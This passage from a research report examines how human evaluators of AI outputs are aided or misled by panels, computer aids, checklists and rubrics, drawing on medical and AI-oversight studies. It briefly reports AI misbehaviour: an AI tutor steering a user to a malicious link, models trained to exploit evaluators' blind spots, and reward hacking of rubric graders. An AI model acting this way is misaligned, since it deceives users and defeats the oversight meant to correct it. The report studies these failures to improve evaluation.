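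In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the freelancers' errors probably shared a cause, the model's answer, so showing the same answer to more freelancers would have done little to help.

Comparable figures for commercial training data are scarce. A review cited by Jafari and colleagues found that most major RLHF papers don't report how well their evaluators agreed.

Developers can reduce the correlation between evaluators' errors by giving evaluators different jobs. Suppose two people check programs, and each overlooks a fifth of the faults completely and misses one in eight of the rest. If both overlook the same fifth, they will together miss 21% of all faults. If one runs unusual tests and the other reads the code, so that they overlook different fifths, they will together miss only 6%. This is lower than the 9% expected from independent errors, because each person catches seven in eight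 of the faults that the other completely overlooks.

A simple majority vote is less suitable when evaluators have different jobs. If only one of three evaluators reads the configuration files, the other two will outvote the one who could have noticed that the tests were switched off. For definite faults, it makes more sense to let any evaluator report a problem and send the evidence to an arbitrator, who can dismiss false reports. The arbitrator should know what the evaluator found but doesn't need to know how senior the evaluator is or how many colleagues disagreed.

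Arbitration is harder to justify when evaluators disagree about values. Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion could make experts conform to the group, and that choosing a winner would force someone to abandon a reasonable clinical philosophy. They suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start, keeping their ratings separate and treating strong disagreement as a reason for caution. This argument doesn't apply to factual disputes, such as whether a program crashes or a court ruling exists. Asking the evaluators what evidence would change their minds can help distinguish the two kinds of dispute. If they name the same test or document, somebody can check it; otherwise, the developer has to decide which view the model should follow.

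The method of combining ratings determines whether one rater's strong preference shapes what the model learns, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose one psychiatrist in three raises a score from 2 to 5 when a reply includes a reminder that it comes from an AI, and the other two don't care. The average score rises by one point, so training on averages would teach the model to add the reminder. In a majority vote between two otherwise equal replies, the first psychiatrist's vote would matter only if the other two split. If both even slightly preferred the reply without the reminder, training on the majority vote would teach the model to leave it out.

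### What training does to a panel

As training removes the faults that at least one evaluator catches, more of the remaining faults will be ones that every evaluator misses. The correlation between evaluators' misses should then rise, and a panel that starts out as informative as five independent evaluators could end up as informative as two. No one has yet measured this directly.

Varied methods make exploitation harder, because a bad output has to get past several checks. They could also help developers notice exploitation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs became harder to read after training but still passed simple tests. If some evaluators had only run tests and others had only read the code, the testers' approval might have risen while the readers' approval fell. Developers could have seen this by keeping the two sets of ratings separate, but might have missed it if they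 recorded only the average.

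## Computer aids and the evaluator who defers to them

A second opinion can also come from a machine. Software already marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and developers are building models that criticise other models' answers, check their facts or suggest a verdict to the evaluator. Such an aid may draw on knowledge that nobody on a panel of evaluators has. The main danger is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without giving contrary evidence due weight.

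### Accuracy where the aid is right and where it is wrong

Let a be the share of cases on which the aid is right, q₁ the evaluator's accuracy on those cases, and q₀ the evaluator's accuracy on the cases where the aid is wrong. Then

accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

Suppose an aid is right about 80 outputs out of 100.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the aid is right (q₁) | 75% | 92% |
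| Accuracy where the aid is wrong (q₀) | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all 100 outputs | 70% | 77.6% |

A developer who measured only the last row would adopt the aid and miss that the evaluator now gets right only 4 of the 20 cases the aid gets wrong, down from 10. The aid alone scores 80%, so the developer would get an even higher score by using it without the evaluator.

As aids improve, average accuracy becomes a worse guide to how well evaluators catch the aids' mistakes. In this example, the aid raises evaluators' accuracy by 17 percentage points where it is right and lowers it by 30 where it is wrong, so it raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 64% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, it would raise the average by almost 15 points, but evaluators would still catch only a fifth of its mistakes.

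An evaluator who checks a model adds something only where the model is wrong. If the aid is that model, or tends to make the same mistakes, q₀ is therefore the figure that matters.

### Marks on a mammogram

Mammography has the longest record with such aids. In 1998, US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an estimate that CAD cost over $400 million a year. She also cites studies that found it had little benefit for cancer detection in practice. She argues that the problem is partly that developers usually tested CAD on sets of images in which cancer was common.

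Kunar's own experiments show that marks can mislead. Twenty volunteers with a little training searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. A mark fell on 60 of the cancers, another 20 had a mark in the wrong place, and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy images also had a false mark. When the marks appeared together with the image, the volunteers missed 29% of the cancers. When they had to answer before seeing the marks, they missed 21%, without raising more false alarms.

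The late marks helped mainly when the mark was in the wrong place. When it was correct, people did slightly worse with late marks, missing 11% of cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they defended their first answer. Kunar found no overall change in d′, which is hard to reconcile with fewer misses and no increase in false alarms, so the result needs repeating. In another of her experiments, volunteers could choose whether to see the marks. They requested the marks on only 34% of images and missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% against 26%), although they also raised fewer false alarms.

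Looking first can't be the whole remedy, though, because US rules already required radiologists to read the image before seeing the marks, and CAD's results were still disappointing. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew marks were coming examined less of the image beforehand, as if they expected the software to catch whatever they skipped.

### Wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology gave readers a suggested rating instead of a mark on the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, and that the first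 ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, while 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues never had radiologists read without the aid, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. Nobody knows how many of the 12 cases they would have got right alone. The aid was also unlike most products in clinics, in that it made no errors at first and was then wrong 30% of the time.

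*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, included the missing comparison by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but the AI clearly caused inexperienced readers to make errors they would not otherwise have made.

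False reassurance may be worse than a false mark, because it gives the reader nothing to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report, describes a study in which the median reader's detection rate dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so the aid had apparently changed where they looked as well as what they concluded.

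Warnings do not seem to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice from a system they had been told was unreliable. It also cites a pathology aid that improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases, the pattern shown in the first table of this section.

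### The Swedish trial

In contrast to this record, a Swedish trial of AI in screening was a large success. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. The software drew marks only on examinations that scored 8 or more, and the radiologists looked at the images without the marks before turning them on.

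Among the first 80,033 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings (46,345 against 83,231) and had more cancers detected (244 against 203). Extra detections alone prove little, since some may be harmless tumours. The main outcome was therefore the number of cancers found between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that number after two years of follow-up.

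| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial rules out an increase of more than 18% at the usual confidence level. The detection rate was higher for invasive cancers but not for those confined to the milk ducts, so the increase in detection does not consist of the least dangerous tumours.

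Gommers and colleagues did not report how well radiologists detected the cancers that the AI scored low. In earlier studies of the same software, only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had received a score of 10. Most of the others would now get one reader instead of two, and that reader would know the AI had rated the risk as low. Gains elsewhere made up for any loss in detection there, which is good for the women screened, but q₀ is still unknown.

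### What the successful aid did differently

The Swedish software mostly directed where radiologists spent their effort. It assigned a second radiologist to the tenth of examinations where cancer was most likely, whereas early CAD added marks to a radiologist's ordinary workload. It also showed no marks on about 70% of examinations, to avoid distraction and false alarms. It was a real system whose errors occurred naturally, and 14 of the 16 radiologists who used it had spent more than five years in breast imaging.

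The source of the software's training labels may matter most for evaluators. Lång and colleagues note that biopsies supplied the labels for more than 10,000 cancers in the training database, and that these included places on earlier mammograms where radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. The software could therefore learn what people miss. An aid trained only on radiologists' opinions would probably have repeated their oversights.

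Another arrangement uses the AI as an independent reader. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Swedish study, led by Dembrower, that compared combinations of readers in the same women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, the AI alone found 246, and all three together found 269. The gains were small, but the AI found some cancers that both radiologists had missed.

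No study has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. Accuracy alone probably explains part of the newer software's success.

### Evidence without a verdict

Experiments on evaluators have come closer to separating what helps them in a computer aid from what misleads them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked evaluators recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. A second AI system did the same job by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

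The AI was right 87.7% of the time, a single evaluator 75.1% and a majority of evaluators 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest produced an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues then asked what to show the people who judged the uncertain sentences. They divided evaluators into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

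| What evaluators saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
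| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. The fullest display raised accuracy most where the AI was right and lowered it most where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evaluators had read several warnings that the AI's material could be misleading, but neither the warnings nor the display of the AI's confidence protected them. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed showing radiologists the probability of each output as one remedy, and this result counts against it.

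In a further round with more evaluators per sentence, majority votes by evaluators who saw the quotations brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%, about 70 fewer errors than the 236 the AI made alone. The figure is somewhat inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to score it, and because the evaluators had been practising. By a later round, individuals' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the display with verdicts and confidence now lowered their accuracy, so an aid that helps beginners may need to be removed once they have learned the task.

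### Following a wrong suggestion

An aid that finds evidence is well suited to fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, from science questions to transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The researchers picked the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed evaluators its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final test, evaluators' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

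Where the model was right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, 61% of responses still adopted one of its suggestions. Some of those responses were correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right, so a little under half of all responses to these questions repeated one of the model's mistakes.

Even so, evaluators' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong didn't fall. It was 19.3% without help and 24.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted wrong answers, but on such hard questions most would have been wrong anyway. Xu and colleagues also let everyone use other AI tools, so some of the "unaided" evaluators may have had help too.

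They also tested a different kind of aid, which split each question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the rest to a person. This worked for questions that chain several facts together, but on the few deception transcripts in the test, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor steered a user towards a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The aid divided the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Inattentional blindness can make people overlook what their instructions leave out, and the aid had rewritten the instructions without mentioning suspicious behaviour.

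### When help removes corrections

The largest experiment, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included transcripts that might contain lies, plans that might be dangerous for an agent to carry out, and factual questions. Some evaluators worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in random order and with reasons. A third group worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini, which had already filled in the answers it was confident about. The most common answer among three evaluators counted as the human verdict.

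| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

In the first row, one aid made almost no difference and the other helped slightly. On the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided evaluators answered about 500 correctly, while evaluators who saw the candidates answered about 280 correctly. The miss rate on dangerous plans rose from 10.3% to 18.8% with the candidates and to 15.1% with the subtasks, while evaluators judged more safe plans correctly. The aids seem to have made people more willing to call a plan safe.

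Offering alternatives did not help people spot when the model's first choice was wrong. When the model's favourite answer was wrong and another candidate was right, evaluators choosing from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on a set of possible lies and 16% on a set about what users prefer. Choosing at random from the three candidates would have been right about a third of the time. Evaluators didn't know which candidate the model favoured, so either the reasons given for that candidate were more persuasive or the same answer appealed to both people and the model. The subtasks had a different flaw, because on questions about the world's cultures the model had filled in 96% of the answers, which left people little to do but approve them.

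These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the aided evaluators may have differed in skill from the unaided ones. A difference in skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a weaker group should do worse everywhere, and the aided groups did better where the model was right. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Each aid also used a different model, so the experiment can't show whether candidates or subtasks are the better design. The scoring relied on the models' answers in a separate run, not on the advice each person saw.

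A data-handling error at first accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on the culture questions. The software that extracted answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided responses to those questions and almost none of the responses given with subtasks. Shi and colleagues later corrected the error.

By contrast, Xu and colleagues' aid did not reduce accuracy where the model was wrong. But they tested only questions on which the model was unsure, and unaided people answered just 19% of the ones it got wrong correctly, so the aid could not lower their accuracy much. Each of the three aided groups answered between 20% and 25% of those questions correctly. Aids may do the most harm where people could have corrected the model by themselves.

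### Choosing between person and model

If aids damage people's judgement, a developer might leave the evaluator unaided and decide afterwards whether to use the evaluator's answer or the AI's. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided evaluators were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a developer who always knew which to believe could in principle raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

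People also complement a model better than another model does. The errors of people and a model correlated at 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, even though different companies built them. By the formula for the worth of a panel, a person and a model count as only 1.4 independent judges, and the two models as only 1.25.

It is hard to know when to believe the evaluators and when to believe the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of assistance. Even when they kept the best-performing rule for each combination, which favours the method, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 and agreement among evaluators had an AUC of 0.64, both too low to pick out most of the useful corrections. Evaluators who had worked through the subtasks were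 also more confident, so the rules chose their answers more often, with no gain in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the model alone, partly because their model was 19 points more accurate than the evaluators. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Jain and colleagues did better because their AI had a fairly reliable measure of its own uncertainty on a single, well-understood task. A rule that accepts a model's confident answers would also never send its confident mistakes to a person.

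The subject of the case might be a better guide than confidence. In a set of conversations with manipulative assistants, Xu and colleagues found that people tended to notice social manipulation, such as coaxing a user to track down a researcher's email address, while the model tended to detect technical threats, such as suspicious links. But this pattern comes from a small number of cases read after the fact. When Shi and colleagues tried to route items by their content, the router also overrode more of the AI's correct answers.

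### What aids do well

Evaluators can still benefit greatly from an aid that has knowledge they lack. Both of Shi and colleagues' aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when the law or medicine justifies treating groups of people differently, where the model was often right and people were often wrong. But an aid can lower accuracy when it guesses at answers that evaluators could look up. On factual questions that called for a web search, the candidate answers, which the aid had produced without searching, lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

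AI critics are a promising form of help because they point to particular faults. In Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, improved the performance of individual evaluators, although evaluator and critic together did no better than the critic alone. If a critique identifies line 40 as failing on an empty list, a programmer can test that case. The critic has then corrected the search error, and evaluators can use their own knowledge to judge whether the fault is real. Xu and colleagues' data contain six deceptive transcripts that evaluators passed as harmless when working alone but judged correctly after seeing the model's suggestions.

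The danger is greater when a critic finds nothing. An evaluator can check a reported bug, but must repeat the whole search to confirm that a program has none. The radiologists whose AI wrongly cleared a cancer looked less. A critic's display would be safer if it listed findings and never labeled a program clean, though no one has tested this on evaluators.

Another way to guard against deference is to show evaluators opposing arguments, as in debate, where two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Jain and colleagues' evaluators over-relied on material that argued for one answer, but not when the same material was presented as opposing arguments. Earlier experiments they cite also found that explanations on both sides reduced over-reliance, but made people ignore more good advice. In Jain and colleagues' own test, the opposing arguments did not improve accuracy. That result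 may not apply to debate in general, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and evaluators had to read twice as much as in any other group. In other work, debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, which will often be the case when people evaluate very capable models.

### An aid with the model's own blind spots

Using a model to help people judge a related model is cheap and convenient, but the resulting deference can meet all three conditions for an exploitable error. The error depends on features the evaluated model can learn to produce, because a person who trusts the aid will tend to miss any fault the aid misses. Every evaluator who uses the same aid shares the error. Nothing corrects it later if the developer uses the same aid, or a closely related one, in the final tests.

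An aid can make each evaluator more accurate but make a panel's majority vote less accurate. Suppose unaided evaluators each miss 30% of faults, independently, and an aid catches 80% of faults. Evaluators who use the aid miss 10% of the faults it catches and 80% of those it misses, so each misses 24% overall. A majority vote of nine unaided evaluators would miss only 10% of faults, while a majority vote of nine aided evaluators would miss 20%, including nearly all the faults the aid misses. Real evaluators are less independent than this, so the actual loss in accuracy would be smaller.

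Training makes the shared blind spot matter more. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are faulty, evaluators approve 95% of the sound ones, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of outputs that a single evaluator approves.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Evaluators without the aid | Evaluators with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 7.3% | 5.9% |
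| After two rounds | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The aid looks like an improvement at the start and after one round. By the second round it is a handicap, because it can't detect almost any of the remaining faults, and evaluators who use it now miss 76% of the faults. Nothing in the first round's results indicates that this will happen. The example overstates how well unaided evaluators would do, since they have blind spots of their own.

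No published experiment has trained a model on the ratings of aided evaluators and measured this. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor, but did not test it. The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that an aid from another company would only partly help, and two models from the same company may well share more errors. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about mistakes that no human would think to look for also applies, because an aid from the same family may not check for them either.

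Medical research suggests training the aid on what later proved true. Developers could train a critic on bugs found after evaluators had approved the program, as the Swedish software was trained on cancers that radiologists had overlooked. A critic trained on evaluators' approval would learn evaluators' mistakes, which it is supposed to catch. Developers could also keep some evaluators unaided and record their verdicts separately, so that a gap between aided and unaided evaluators would show up as training went on.

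Measuring q₀ directly is not difficult where a reference standard exists. A developer could run the aid on several hundred programs with known bugs and select those it wrongly passes as sound. The developer could then mix these with enough other programs that evaluators can't guess the purpose, and randomly assign evaluators to work with or without the aid. If the aided group catches fewer of the bugs, the aid is making evaluators miss errors they would otherwise have corrected, however much it raises their average performance. The developer would have to repeat the test with new bugs after each round of training.

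## Training, checklists and rubrics

Developers can also try to improve evaluators' judgement by training them or giving them written lists of what to check. In medicine, both approaches have mostly had small effects. Teaching doctors about particular diseases and giving them specific things to check have worked better than general advice on how to think.

### Teaching doctors to recognise biases

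Bias training teaches doctors about common biases such as anchoring, how they lead to wrong diagnoses and how to counter them. Experts disagree about whether it works. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the evidence mixed but on balance favourable. Norman (2016) concluded that teaching doctors to recognise biases did not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits.

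Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Mamede and colleagues point out that courses made doctors more aware of biases, but error rates stayed the same whenever researchers measured them. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, for example, all 24 trainee doctors named biases in their own cases, an average of 3.7 per case, but naming a bias afterwards does not show that a doctor diagnoses better.

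Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether experts agree on which biases a case shows. They recruited 37 doctors from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who presumably knew more about biases than most doctors. The doctors read eight written cases and picked out the biases in each from a list. Half the cases had outcomes implying that the diagnosis was right, and half had outcomes implying that it was wrong. The doctors reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on individual biases, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is at or barely above chance.

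This helps explain why bias training has done poorly. The participants seem to have inferred many of the biases from the outcome, which a doctor making a diagnosis does not yet know. A shortcut that leads to the wrong diagnosis probably feels much like one that leads to the right one. The experiment does not show that biases are imaginary, because the cases were ambiguous and people may notice things in their own thinking that a written account leaves out. But trained doctors have to spot a bias while working on the case, which is probably harder than spotting it on paper.

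A warning that an AI's advice may mislead has the same weakness, because it does not identify the misleading advice. The evaluators in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment read several such warnings and still trusted the AI too much.

### Prompts to think again

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested the mnemonic SLOW, which prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They randomly assigned volunteers, from medical students to senior doctors, to attempt ten online cases with or without it. Participants solved an average of 2.8 cases with the prompts and 3.1 without them.

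About three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 76 participants instead of the planned 168. The researchers had hoped for a benefit of one whole case, and even with this small sample the 95% confidence interval still excludes a benefit of more than about half a case. The prompts did not significantly slow people down either, so some participants may have clicked through them. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and felt it made them more thoughtful. Evaluators' enthusiasm for a new procedure would likewise be weak evidence that it works.

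Structured reflection is more specific. In the version Mamede and colleagues used for teaching, doctors write down their first diagnosis, the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect but do not see. They then do the same for each alternative and rate how likely each diagnosis is. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, found that guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor who uses guided reflection does better than about 65% of those who do not. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) also found consistent benefits from guided reflection.

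The question about missing findings could be especially useful to evaluators. One freelancer in Recchia and colleagues' study accepted an answer after finding nothing that disputed it. A form could have asked what evidence the freelancer would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and whether the search would have found it. But someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to answer those questions.

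### Lists with and without the answer

General diagnostic checklists contain reminders such as "Did I obtain a complete medical history?", while disease-specific ones list the possible causes of a symptom. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a disease-specific list leaves out the correct diagnosis. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group had no help, and another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only half of their cases. The researchers had warned these students that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

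| | Correct diagnosis | Confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 59 | 3.0 |
| Prompt to list diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3.5 |
| List that included the answer | 75% | 73 | 3.9 |
| List that omitted the answer | 43% | 68 | 4.3 |

The prompt made no clear difference. Students who received only the prompt wrote down the correct diagnosis 69% of the time but chose it only 53% of the time, so thinking of the answer did not ensure that they chose it. A list that included the correct diagnosis helped a great deal. With a list that omitted it, accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, which could be due to chance, but the rise in confidence was statistically significant. An incomplete checklist can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. The experiment tested students on one symptom, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

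Across many experiments, the average benefit of such tools is small. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After leaving out three studies that had trained people to use the tool, it found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. It suggested that hospitals could use such tools routinely. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, concluded that diagnostic checklists were not ready for clinical use. It found benefits mainly in difficult cases and among junior clinicians, and warned that researchers had not studied harms such as overdiagnosis enough. The two conclusions differ mainly on whether a small benefit in experiments justifies clinical use, rather than on the size of the benefit.

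Checklists have worked much better in surgery and infection control than in diagnosis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites a surgical checklist that reduced complications and deaths in hospital. AHRQ explains that successful checklists name specific tasks, such as "Wash your hands with soap", and keep people from forgetting or skipping something they already know how to do. Diagnosis has fewer such steps.

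Some steps in evaluating AI output are specific enough for a checklist, such as "look up every court decision the memo cites" or "run the program on an empty list." Anyone can see whether the evaluator has done them, and they should reduce search errors. An item like "consider whether the argument is sound" resembles the general reminders that have done little for doctors.

### Teaching what separates look-alikes

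The best-supported alternative to bias training is Mamede and colleagues' two-hour exercise, in which doctors learned which findings distinguish similar diseases. Doctors who had studied the relevant diseases named the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.30 times across three cases, compared with 0.60 for those who had not. Mamede and colleagues compare the exercise to a vaccine because its protection is partial, specific to certain diseases and likely to need renewal.

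Evaluators could study pairs of outputs that look equally good but differ in one important respect, such as two programs, only one of which checks who is logged in. They would write down the difference and then compare their notes with an expert's. If this training protects only against the kinds of error it covers, as it did for doctors, a course on security flaws would not help evaluators spot invented citations. Developers would also have to write new lessons as model training removed the faults that evaluators had learned to recognise.

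The evidence described here for bias training, structured reflection and look-alike exercises comes from doctors and students, so we can only infer that these methods would help people who evaluate AI. Evaluators already use written criteria and practice sessions, and researchers have begun to measure how well those work.

### Whether rubrics produce agreement

A rubric resembles a disease-specific checklist, except that it also determines the score. HealthBench, a test of AI health advice, provides a large set of human judgements made with rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In each one, one of 186 physicians decided whether a reply met a given criterion, yes or no. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement on the rest could be due to chance, because 77% of all decisions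 were "yes". A rough calculation that corrects for chance gives a kappa of only a little under 0.4.

Rewording the criteria might not help much. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in how much the physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, although strictness had caused much of the disagreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Strictness may affect yes-or-no judgments less than ratings on a five-point scale, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

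Most of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing context is therefore a sensible remedy, but this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Every physician had the criteria, so we can't tell from the data how much physicians would have disagreed without them.

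People can also read the same criterion differently. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers developed rubrics with the communities concerned, and a colleague who had not met the participants then tried to apply them. Agreement was particularly low for images of blind people's guide canes. The colleague took one criterion to forbid any embellishment, because the written rubric left out the context that explained it.

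Experts who write their own rubrics can disagree about what to grade before grading begins. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same tasks and scored the answers. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same task differed by an average of 3.6 items. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, and in one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Giving everyone the same rubric would hide this disagreement, because one author's view would decide the result.

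Total scores can look more reliable than the criterion scores that make them up. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters marked students' answers rather than AI outputs. In economics, they disagreed on most individual criteria but agreed more closely on the total, because some of the disagreements cancelled out. A developer who checks agreement only on total scores could overlook a criterion that evaluators apply almost arbitrarily.

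### Whether rubrics produce accuracy

There is less evidence on accuracy. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each task without seeing the answers, so that an impressive answer could not influence the criteria. The questions also covered requirements that the user had not stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

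AI judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with rubrics written by models. Two people also judged 100 of the pairs of answers, and they chose the better answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with the models' rubrics.

This is encouraging evidence that a good rubric can direct people's attention past surface polish. But the human test was very small, and both conditions used a rubric, so it can't show whether experts' rubrics help or models' rubrics hurt compared with having none. The "better" answer was also the one earlier evaluators had preferred, which is a weaker reference standard than software tests. Kämmer and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the gap between experts' and models' rubrics, since a list helps mainly when it contains what matters, and models often left out the unstated requirements.

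### What models learn from a rubric

A model trained on rubric scores can learn to satisfy the rubric's items without having the quality they are meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model as the grader. They then had three stronger models check the grader's decisions.

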